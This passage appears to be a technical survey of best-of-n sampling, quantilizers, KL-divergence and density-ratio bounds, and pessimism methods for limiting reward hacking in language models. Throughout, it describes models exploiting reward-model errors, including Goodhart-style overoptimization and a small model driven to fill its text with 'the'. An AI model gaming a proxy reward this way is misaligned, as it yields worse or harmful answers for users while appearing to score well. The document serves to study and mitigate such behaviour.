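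Sriraman and Block prove that once the developer has fixed M, drawing more samples does not worsen their variant's performance guarantee, whereas the guarantee for best-of-n worsens as n grows. They describe the variant as provably eliminating reward hacking, but the proof covers only this guarantee, and the developer still has to choose M well. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever this property isn't needed. They measure performance by win rate, the share of comparisons that an answer wins against a fresh draw from the base model. A disaster counts as one lost comparison, the same as a loss over a slightly clumsy sentence, so going from no disasters to 64 in a million would lower the win rate by at most 0.000064.

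### Proposals to treat best-of-n as a quantilizer

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) describes sampling repeatedly from a trained model and returning the top output as the naive way to quantilize. In another forum discussion, a commenter calls best-of-n a simpler method that is "almost as good" as a quantilizer, and mentions choosing randomly from the top of the sample as an alternative. The comparison at equal caps supports this claim if the aim is a high score, but best-of-n needs nearly twice a quantilizer's cap to reach the same average percentile.

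Jermyn doubted that quantilizing was very useful. Stronger selection makes the output more capable but moves it further from the answers that people have reason to trust, so in his view a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. Stronger selection also takes more compute, because halving q doubles the number of samples. A commenter on the post agreed that quantilizers don't make a generative model safer, but argued that they are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from such a model, in cases where the base distribution is safe and mild selection is enough. This comparison is the relevant one for a developer deciding between best-of-n and heavy reinforcement learning.

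Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, call quantilization closely related to the KL penalties that developers use in training language models. They warn that a model that stays close to an imitation of trusted people may not stay close to the people themselves. Best-of-n code becomes an approximate quantilizer if it returns one of the k highest-scoring samples instead of the highest. For language models, quantilizers are therefore more practical than the LessWrong entry suggests when it calls them more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

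Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In the pinball task, a player can run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. The proxy reward was the game's score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for time spent on this trick. Carey trained a network to imitate the top-scoring fraction of 380 recorded games, which is similar to what Meta did with its best-of-n samples. The other two tasks rewarded a car for moving to the right, when the real aim was to reach a finishing line, and a one-legged robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to hop along.

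The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than reinforcement learning on the proxy in all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in pinball. Only pinball met the theorem's conditions, since its hidden penalty could never be negative. The pinball result doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives a lower bound on performance but doesn't guarantee an improvement on the base distribution. The trained networks also only approximated the quantilizer, so even the lower bound was not certain to hold.

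### Choosing n from the bound

A developer who accepts the bound can use it to choose n. Measure the proxy reward by percentile, so that the base model averages 0.5, and suppose the true reward equals the percentile except for disasters, each of which costs a further 10,000 units. At one in a million, disasters cost the base model an average of 0.01. Under best-of-n this cost is at most 0.01n, so the expected true reward is at least

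$$\frac{n}{n+1} - 0.01n$$

This guarantee is 0.49 for the base model (n = 1), peaks at 0.81 for n = 9, and falls to 0.34 at n = 64, which is below the base model. A quantilizer that keeps the top seventh guarantees 0.86. If the loss from a disaster exceeded about 167,000 units, even choosing the better of two answers would lower the guarantee.

The calculation gives a definite answer without relying on the reward model, but it requires knowing how often disasters occur under the base model and what they cost, which the developer may not know. It is also very cautious. The resulting n is the same whether the reward model reliably ranks disasters last or ranks them first, because the bound covers the worst case. The limit of ne follows from counting draws, without any theory of quantilizers. Taylor's work adds a proof that someone who knows only the average cost can't get more proxy reward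 under the same cap, and a reason to separate the cap from the number of samples.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses measured losses to decide how much caution is needed. The method starts with a policy known to be safe, records of what happened when it acted, and a new policy optimized for reward. The user sets the tolerable level of risk. The method reweights each recorded loss by how much more likely the action is under the new policy, then searches for the loosest cap on the density ratio that keeps the estimated risk, plus a margin for limited data, within the tolerance. It enforces the cap by rejecting some of the new policy's proposals. If the records show that the new policy's favoured actions rarely cause losses, the cap can be much looser than Taylor's worst case would allow. In the paper's experiments on designing biological molecules, a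 moderate cap even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs.

This guarantee concerns the average loss, like the no-harm guarantee of Schweisthal and colleagues. If the records contain no disaster, reweighting them can't show whether the new policy makes one more likely.

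## What the KL formula does and does not bound

Researchers usually measure how far best-of-n moves from the base model by the KL divergence instead of the density-ratio cap. Many calculate it from n alone:

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 1.40 nats for n = 10, 3.17 for n = 64 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Researchers plot reward against this KL divergence to compare methods, and they take a small value as a sign that the model has kept its original abilities. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) suggests that limits on the KL divergence may also help risk-management teams keep a deployed model close to a safe one. Such a limit does restrict how common a rare disaster can become, but in the running example it allows disasters in up to about 27% of answers, while the density-ratio cap allows at most 0.0064%.

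### Where the formula comes from

When there are no ties, best-of-n gives an answer at percentile F a density ratio of nFⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-n returns:

$$\text{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln F]$$

If F is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln F follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The draw with the highest F has the smallest −ln F. The smallest of n independent values from this distribution averages 1/n, so the average of ln F for that draw is −1/n, and the formula follows.

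The first term, ln n, is the logarithm of the density-ratio cap. The second term approaches 1 as n grows, so for large n the KL divergence is about one nat less than ln n.

### Repeated answers make the formula too high

The derivation assumes that every answer has negligible probability under the base model. Beirami and colleagues proved that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, the base model gives each of two answers half the time, and the reward model prefers one of them. Best-of-n can at most double the preferred answer's probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

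The formula can overestimate the KL divergence because a common answer covers a range of percentiles. Its density ratio is the average of nFⁿ⁻¹ over that range, and replacing different ratios with their average can only lower the KL divergence. In the earlier example with short and long answers, the KL divergence at n = 8 was 0.67 nats, but the formula gives 1.20.

The formula's error depends on the prompt. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64, the error is below 0.01 nats as long as δ is below about one in a million. Prompts that call for long answers easily meet this condition, but those with short factual answers don't. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found the formula loose even at n ≈ 20.

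They also propose an estimator that uses the base model's probability for the answer that best-of-n returned. In the example with short and long answers, it averages 0.72 nats, much closer to the true 0.67. Their numerical tests suggest that its average never falls below the true KL divergence, but they haven't proved this. Someone who only needs an upper bound on drift from the base model can keep using the old formula, since the true KL divergence never exceeds it.

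### The best reward for a given KL

Beirami and colleagues also bound best-of-n's win rate against the base model. If n + 1 answers are drawn and best-of-n chooses from n of them, the highest scorer is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Best-of-n's choice therefore beats the remaining answer with probability n/(n + 1), or 98.5% for n = 64. Ties lower the win rate, which never exceeds 75% in the two-answer example. This calculation compares answers using the same reward model that selected them, so the win rate describes the proxy reward.

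One way to judge best-of-n is to compare it with the rule that gets the highest average proxy reward at the same KL divergence. That rule multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ gives stronger selection. If the scores are percentiles, best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.40 nats and an average score of 0.9091, while the best possible average at that divergence is 0.9095. According to Beirami and colleagues, Gui and colleagues similarly found in their 2024 paper on the BoNBoN training method that the gap in win rate between best-of-n and the best possible rule is small when every individual answer is very unlikely.

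Best-of-n can do worse when the sizes of the scores matter, because it uses only their order. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-5 has an average score of 0.28 and a KL divergence of 0.60 nats. The optimal rule reaches 0.37 at the same KL divergence by putting more probability on the third answer, whose score is five times the second's. Best-of-n comes close to the optimum only at about n = 50.

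The paper's remedy, soft best-of-n, draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(r/λ). Its distance from the optimal rule falls in proportion to 1/n. With percentile scores, λ = 0.1 and n = 64, the theorem bounds that distance at 0.06 nats, so the guarantee is informative at a practical setting.

Soft selection can also tighten the limit on disasters. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no single draw can be chosen with probability above 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−1/λ)), even if it scores 1 and all the others score 0. Multiplying this bound by n caps the density ratio. For n = 64 and λ = 1/3, the cap is 15.5 instead of 64, although the average percentile is only about 0.7. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a KL bound equal to the logarithm of this cap. They also find that soft selection reduces overoptimization, especially when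 the proxy reward is poor.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured how close best-of-n comes to the optimum with real reward models. They showed how to estimate the highest achievable reward at each KL divergence using only the base model's answers, typically fewer than a thousand per prompt. On two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and responding safely to harmful prompts, best-of-n was on or near the optimum at every n up to 10,000. The reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO fell well below it, as did DPO, which trains directly on comparisons without a reward model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider best-of-n impractical for deployment at the high end, where it needed nearly 10,000 draws per prompt.

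They measured only the reward that each method was optimizing, and left out reward hacking because they said others had already established it. Being near the optimum therefore does not protect a method against a flawed score. A method can get the most proxy reward for its KL divergence by returning the answers that the reward model overrates most.

### Quantilizers look worse by this measure

Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing answers until one reaches a chosen score. If a share w of the base model's answers reaches that score, each of those answers becomes 1/w times as likely and the others never appear. This is a quantilizer with q = w, although w differs between prompts when the score is fixed. Its KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/w), a result that OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives for sampling from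 any subset of answers.

Beirami and colleagues concluded that best-of-n gives a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Taylor's theorem favours the quantilizer when the limit is on the density ratio instead. The table shows both comparisons, with scores measured by percentile:

| Rule | KL (nats) | Highest density ratio | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 10 | 0.909 |
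| Best possible rule at this KL | 1.40 | 11 | 0.910 |
| Quantilizer, top 24.6% | 1.40 | 4.1 | 0.877 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 2.30 | 10 | 0.950 |

At equal KL divergence, best-of-10 beats the quantilizer by about three percentage points, but it lets the most favoured answers become 10 times as likely instead of 4.1 times. With an equal cap on that increase, the quantilizer beats best-of-10 by about four points but has the higher KL divergence. A developer who mainly wants to preserve the model's usual behaviour might reasonably prefer the first comparison, but the second is the relevant one for rare disasters.

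The quantilizer also uses computation more efficiently, if the developer knows the right threshold. Rewind-and-repeat needs ten draws on average to sample from the top 10%, as many as best-of-10, and Beirami and colleagues acknowledge that rewind-and-repeat raises the reward more for a given amount of computation.

### From a KL divergence to the chance of a disaster

To turn a KL divergence into a limit on disasters, sort all answers into two groups, disasters and everything else. Let e be the probability of a disaster under the base model and p its probability after selection. Merging answers into groups can only lower the KL divergence, so

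$$p\ln\frac{p}{e} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-e} \;\le\; \text{KL}$$

When e is one in a million and the KL divergence is 3.17 nats, the largest p that satisfies this inequality is 0.27. The KL divergence alone cannot give a tighter limit, because a system that returns a disaster 27% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the base model would have a KL divergence of 3.17 nats.

Best-of-64 has the same KL divergence but can return at most 64 disasters per million answers. The next table shows the smallest KL divergence that allows each disaster rate:

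| Disaster rate | Increase over the base model | KL needed (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 in a million | 64 times | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 times | 0.08 |
| 27 in 100 | 270,000 times | 3.17 |

Making a rare event much more likely can add little to the KL divergence because the divergence averages logarithms. If disasters become 10,000 times as likely, their log density ratio is only 9.2. The average weights this by the new disaster rate of 1%, so disasters contribute less than a tenth of a nat.

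This weakness doesn't matter for best-of-n, because the developer knows n and can use the density-ratio cap. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, so a developer who keeps the trained model within 3.17 nats of the base model can rely only on the 27% limit. To guarantee at most 64 disasters per million from the KL divergence alone, the developer would have to keep the divergence below 0.0002 nats. That would allow an average percentile of about 0.506, compared with 0.500 for the base model.

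The Rényi divergence provides measures between the KL divergence and the logarithm of the cap. Its order is adjustable, and higher orders give more weight to large density ratios. At order 1 it is the KL divergence, and as the order rises it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for best-of-n that gives 3.47 nats at order 2 and 3.90 at order 10 when n = 64. By a standard inequality, these values limit the disaster rate to 0.57% and 0.013%, respectively. Although the KL divergence and the logarithm of the cap differ by less than one nat, the disaster limits they give differ by a factor of more than 4,000.

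### How the KL divergence became the standard scale

Much of the later work on overoptimization uses the KL scale and experimental design of the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those comparisons. When they optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

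They fitted a simple curve to each method, using d for the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here R is the gain in gold score over the base model. The coefficient α describes the initial improvement and β the later decline, with separate values for each method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the gold score peaked at n = 32, or 2.5 nats, the curve would return to the base model's level at 10 nats, or n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions on the run with 60,000 draws.

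Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger model did not overoptimize sooner.

Reinforcement learning needed a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. For best-of-n, it grows only with the logarithm of n. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score.

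They therefore warned against using the KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A model can change in ways that don't affect the reward but still raise the KL divergence. A small, targeted change can also alter its behaviour greatly while adding little KL divergence, for example by making rare disasters more common.

Gao and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning acted like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, although the proxy score was higher with it. They cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

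Later work changed the interpretation of these curves more than the basic finding. Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n from the formula, so the true values may be lower. If so, best-of-n uses even less KL divergence relative to reinforcement learning than the curves show. In a 2026 comparison, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found the same advantage over newer training algorithms.

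The square root in the curves also has a partial explanation. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) showed that the improvement in reward depends on the tails of the reward's distribution under the base model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived an exact expression for the largest possible gain, which is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence when rewards follow a normal distribution. These results concern the reward being optimized, so a developer still needs measurements of the true reward to predict where the gold score will peak.

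### When errors have heavy tails

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed that the optimal rule for a given KL divergence is very sensitive to errors in the proxy reward. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the rule multiplies that answer's weight by e^(1/λ), which is 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. Best-of-64 can't make any answer more than 64 times as likely, however large the error.

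*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error that is sometimes enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero.

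Suppose the probability that an answer scores above t is 1/t³. One answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that returns such answers 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15 points and has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that returns answers above a million once in 100,000 times raises the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the probability of exceeding t fell as e^(−t), returning answers above 1,000 in 1% of cases would raise the average by about 10 points and give a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

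If the heavy tail comes entirely from the error, these policies can be no better than the base model in true reward, however high their proxy reward is. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They demonstrated something like it by adding an artificial error, based on the number of times "the" appeared, to the reward of a small language model. They trained the model with a penalty meant to hold the KL divergence near 0.5. The proxy reward passed a billion, and the text filled up with "the".

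Best-of-n can't carry out this construction at ordinary values of n. In the example with 1/t³, the two policies make the extreme answers 10 million and 10 trillion times as likely. Best-of-64 raises the average score from 1.5 to only about 5.4. Zhang and colleagues proved that the average proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a fixed power of ln n for a family of distributions that includes many heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/t³. They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for such rewards, but their theorem limits the proxy reward and doesn't show that the true reward improves.

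Heavy-tailed errors can still remove the benefit of best-of-n, because as n grows, the winning answer's score comes increasingly from a large error. Kwa and colleagues simulated this with independent true rewards and errors, for n from 1 to 65,536. With normally distributed errors, the true reward kept rising with n. With moderately heavy tails, it peaked at an n between 100 and 1,000 in five of six cases and then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, it never rose clearly above the base model's average.

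They proved a related result for selecting every answer above a proxy-reward threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to the base model's level as the threshold rises. This would waste the selection effort, but it wouldn't cause the disaster in the running example, which requires errors that favour harmful answers. The independence assumption excludes such errors.

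The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. Scores for 16,000 answers from Llama 2 7B-chat looked roughly normal, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Returning the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search was limited and covered only one reward model, so it doesn't rule out rare answers with much larger errors.

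Kwa and colleagues' theory predicts that more optimization should keep improving the true reward if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Light tails alone therefore don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed in their 2022 experiment. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in that experiment depended on the true reward, and they give an example of how this can matter. Suppose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on answers with true rewards between −1 and 1. These errors are as often positive as negative and have a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from this middle group, so strong selection for high scores rarely returns an answer with a true reward above 1. This happens even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level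 of true reward.

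## Best-of-n judged by the theory of pessimism

The density-ratio cap and the KL divergence limit how far selection moves from the base model, but neither measures how much true reward a developer loses when the reward model is wrong. The theory of pessimism bounds that loss using the reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers and how often the base model produces good ones. By this theory, best-of-n is not a cautious method, and with a fairly accurate reward model it has no meaningful guarantee after a few hundred draws. A 2026 reply defends best-of-n by changing the measure of success, which also makes the guarantee easier to use.

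### Choosing from data that cannot grow

A system that can experiment has a reason to be optimistic about options it knows little about, because trying them will correct any overestimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns only from existing records, so it can't correct overestimates this way. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimism as the same logic inverted, with the algorithm subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate instead of adding a bonus.

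Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of one treatment, which worked in 70% of cases, and one record each of 20 other treatments, which actually work half the time. About ten of the 20 will have worked in their only recorded case, and a system that picks the highest average will choose one of them. A pessimistic system compares lower confidence limits instead. At the 95% level, the limit is about 68% for the first treatment and 5% for each of those ten, so the system chooses the first.

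*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* separates two sources of regret in such problems. One is spurious correlation, where a poor option looks good by luck because it has few records. The other is intrinsic uncertainty, where the records contain too little about the truly best option. A large enough penalty removes the regret from spurious correlation, but no algorithm can remove the regret from intrinsic uncertainty. The regret of a pessimistic algorithm therefore depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

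Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extended this argument to reward models. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer. For any number of comparisons m, they constructed a problem in which choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward has an average regret of at least 0.1. If the developer first subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and the comparisons cover the good answers, the regret shrinks in proportion to √(d/m), so four times as many comparisons halve it. They suggested that the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which OpenAI had already used in training InstructGPT, was one way to add pessimism.

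### Best-of-n picks the highest estimate

Best-of-n does not lower an answer's score for uncertainty, so it favours answers that the reward model happens to overrate. It is cautious only when n is small, because a few draws rarely include the unusual answers that the reward model badly overrates.

Huang and colleagues turned this into a bound. They fix a prompt and measure the reward model's error on answers drawn from the base model:

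$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}$$

Here r̂ is the proxy reward and r* the true reward. The developer needs to know the error on the answers that best-of-n returns, which are not typical of the base model. That error is the base model's average of the density ratio times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most ε times the square root of the average squared density ratio. The ratio averages 1 under the base model and never exceeds n, so its average square is at most n. This gives

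$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}\,|\hat r - r^*| \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\;\varepsilon$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the base error is 0.05, the bound is 0.2 at n = 16, 0.4 at n = 64 and 0.5 at n = 100. At n = 400 it reaches 1, the largest possible error, and so carries no information. Using the exact density ratio nFⁿ⁻¹ lowers the bound by a factor of about √2, to 0.35 at n = 100, and keeps it informative until about n = 800.

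The improved bound is close to tight. Suppose the reward model is perfect except on the top-scoring 1% of answers, which it overrates by 0.5. Its base error is then 0.05. Best-of-100 returns one of these answers 63% of the time, so its average error is 0.32. Any bound for best-of-100 that uses only the base error has to allow for this case, so it can't be lower than 0.32 when the base error is 0.05.

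The bound is far too loose for rare disasters, however. In the earlier calculation for choosing n, ordinary quality ran from 0 to 1 and a disaster was a loss of 10,000 units. A reward model that misses every one-in-a-million disaster has a base error of 10 units from those disasters alone, and multiplying by √64 gives a bound of 80. The density-ratio cap limits the expected loss from disasters under best-of-64 to 0.64. The bounds differ so much because the base error squares errors before averaging them, which gives a rare, enormous error much more weight than it has in the average loss.

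### Coverage and the best guarantee anyone can have

Regret is relative to a chosen good policy, called the target policy here. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the target's average density ratio, C, averaged over the target's own answers:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{target}}\left[\frac{\text{target}(y)}{\text{base}(y)}\right]$$

A large C means poor coverage. If the base model solves a math problem 20% of the time, a target that gives only correct solutions, in the same proportions as the base model, has C = 5.

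When C is at least 16, provably no method of choosing among sampled answers can guarantee a regret below ¼ε√C, however many answers it draws. With ε = 0.05, this lower bound is 0.05 at C = 16 and 0.25 at C = 400. More computation can't lower the bound, because several different true rewards are consistent with the same scores and the same base error.

For best-of-n, with rewards between 0 and 1 and up to a constant factor that the theorem leaves open, they prove

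$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as the target's. The second term, the error bound from above, rises. The best n is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, and the regret at that n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). Making the reward model ten times as accurate improves this guarantee by a factor of 4.6, while the theoretical limit improves by a factor of ten. Huang and colleagues constructed problems that show regret actually shrinking at this slower rate, and growing with √n when n is too large.

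Best-of-n does better when the target's largest density ratio, C∞, is also small. An n slightly above C∞ then gives a regret of about ε√C∞, which scales with ε in the same way as the limit. The two measures of coverage can differ greatly. For example, if a target behaves like the base model 99% of the time and otherwise gives a kind of answer that the base model produces once in 100,000 draws, its average ratio C is about 11, but its C∞ is 1,000.

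### How InferenceTimePessimism works

Huang and colleagues trace the weakness of best-of-n to its single setting, n, which controls both how many answers it sees and how hard it selects. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has a separate setting β for caution. It works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) over these answers is 1.
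3. Draw a second batch and go through it in order. Accept each answer with probability proportional to max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β), scaled so that an answer with the highest possible score is always accepted.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one further draw.

The quantity in step 2 is the density ratio that the method aims for, which is zero below the threshold and rises linearly above it. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.02, then λ = 0.8, and the ratio rises from 0 at the 80th percentile to 10 at the top. The average score is then 0.933, compared with 0.909 for best-of-10 and 0.950 for the 0.1-quantilizer, both of which also cap the ratio at 10.

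This rule maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the base model, which the paper defines as (C − 1)/2 for a policy whose average density ratio is C. The penalty is a form of pessimism because the reward model can overrate a policy by at most ε√C, so subtracting a penalty that grows with C gives a cautious estimate of the policy's true reward. The caution applies to the whole distribution of answers, and InferenceTimePessimism doesn't estimate how uncertain the reward model is about any particular answer.

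Their proof adds up three possible losses. The reward model may underrate the target, by at most ε√C. The target may have a higher proxy reward than the chosen policy, but only by as much as its larger penalty explains. Finally, the reward model may overrate the chosen policy. The terms that involve the chosen policy's own coverage cancel, which leaves

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \frac{\beta C}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

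With β = ε/√C, the total is 2ε√C, eight times the lower limit. This total assumes the ideal distribution, and sampling adds an error that shrinks as N grows. With β fixed, drawing more answers never weakens the guarantee, a property that Huang and colleagues call scaling-monotonicity.

To see how strong the guarantees are, suppose true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the target is the best sixteenth of the base model's answers, so C and C∞ are both 16. A single answer drawn from the base model has an expected regret of 0.47. For best-of-n, the three losses are at most ε√C, (15/16)ⁿ and εn/√(2n − 1). The second is the chance that n draws are too few to imitate the target.

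| Base error ε | Regret of one ordinary answer | Guarantee for best-of-n at its best n | Guarantee for ideal InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.49 (n = 50) | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.11 (n = 80) | 0.08 |

At a base error of 0.05, best-of-n has no guarantee of beating an ordinary answer, and InferenceTimePessimism barely has one. At 0.01, both guarantees are useful and the gap between them is small. The reward model's accuracy therefore matters more here than the choice of method.

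The more familiar KL penalty doesn't work as well as the chi-squared penalty. It multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r̂/β), and Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in some cases no β achieves the 2ε√C rate. Sampling also takes more draws. With rewards up to 1 and β = 0.1, rejection sampling needs on the order of e¹⁰, or 22,000, answers for the KL version, compared with about ten for the chi-squared version.

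### The experiments are less decisive than the theorems

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on questions with checkable answers from GSM8K (school mathematics), the mathematics and chemistry parts of the multiple-choice test MMLU, and MATH (competition problems). They generated 20,000 answers per prompt and resampled from them. The table gives each method's percentage change in accuracy from the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-8,192 second.

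| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism did better in eight of the twelve cases, but the margins of error are about one point on GSM8K and four to six on the other tasks, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model. As n grew, best-of-n first improved on the base model and then fell below it, while InferenceTimePessimism rose and levelled off.

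The comparison also favours the chi-squared method, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but a fixed and very large n for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block observe that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the chi-squared method, in accuracy or in the number of draws it needed. Adam Block is an author of both papers. The 2025 paper explains why best-of-n should do well on these tasks. When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal target is the set of correct answers in base-model proportions, for which C and C∞ are equal. Under the theory, the chi-squared method should have a clear advantage only with graded rewards, such as marks for the quality of a proof, and these experiments had none.

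### Best-of-n does better when success means winning comparisons

Sriraman and Block object mainly to what the theory measures. Reward models learn from comparisons, which reveal only differences between rewards, as Liu and colleagues explain, and the usual formula for turning comparisons into numbers is an assumption. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-n returns. Sriraman and Block therefore judge a method by its true win rate against the base model, counting ties as half, and the reward model by its pairwise error, the share of pairs of ordinary answers that it puts in the wrong order.

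By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that chooses among sampled answers, up to a logarithmic factor. This is compatible with the 2025 analysis because the problems on which best-of-n fell short there give very high rewards to rare answers. Missing such an answer greatly lowers the expected reward but loses only one comparison. Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared method's win-rate regret can be any number of times larger than that of their own variant.

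Best-of-n still gets worse when n is too large. Their variant, the approximate quantilizer that picks at random from the top N/M of N answers, avoids this. For N up to M, it is ordinary best-of-N. Up to a constant, its win-rate regret is at most

$$\mathcal{E}_M + M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pair}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

where ε_pair is the pairwise error and 𝓔_M is the average amount, under the base model, by which the target's density ratio exceeds M. Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows, which is the sense in which the variant eliminates reward hacking.

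A step in their proof gives a simpler guarantee that doesn't involve a target policy. For large N, the variant's win rate by the reward model's ranking is 1 − 1/(2M). Because no answer becomes more than M times as likely, the true win rate is lower by at most M times the pairwise error. The M that maximizes the guaranteed win rate is therefore about 1/√(2ε_pair), which gives a guarantee of 1 − √(2ε_pair). By the same reasoning, best-of-n has a true win rate of at least n/(n + 1) − nε_pair.

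| Pairs in the wrong order | Guaranteed win rate, variant | Guaranteed win rate, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% (M = 7) | 81% (n = 9) |
| 5% | 68% (M = 3) | 60% (n = 3) |
| 10% | 55% (M = 2) | none above 50% |

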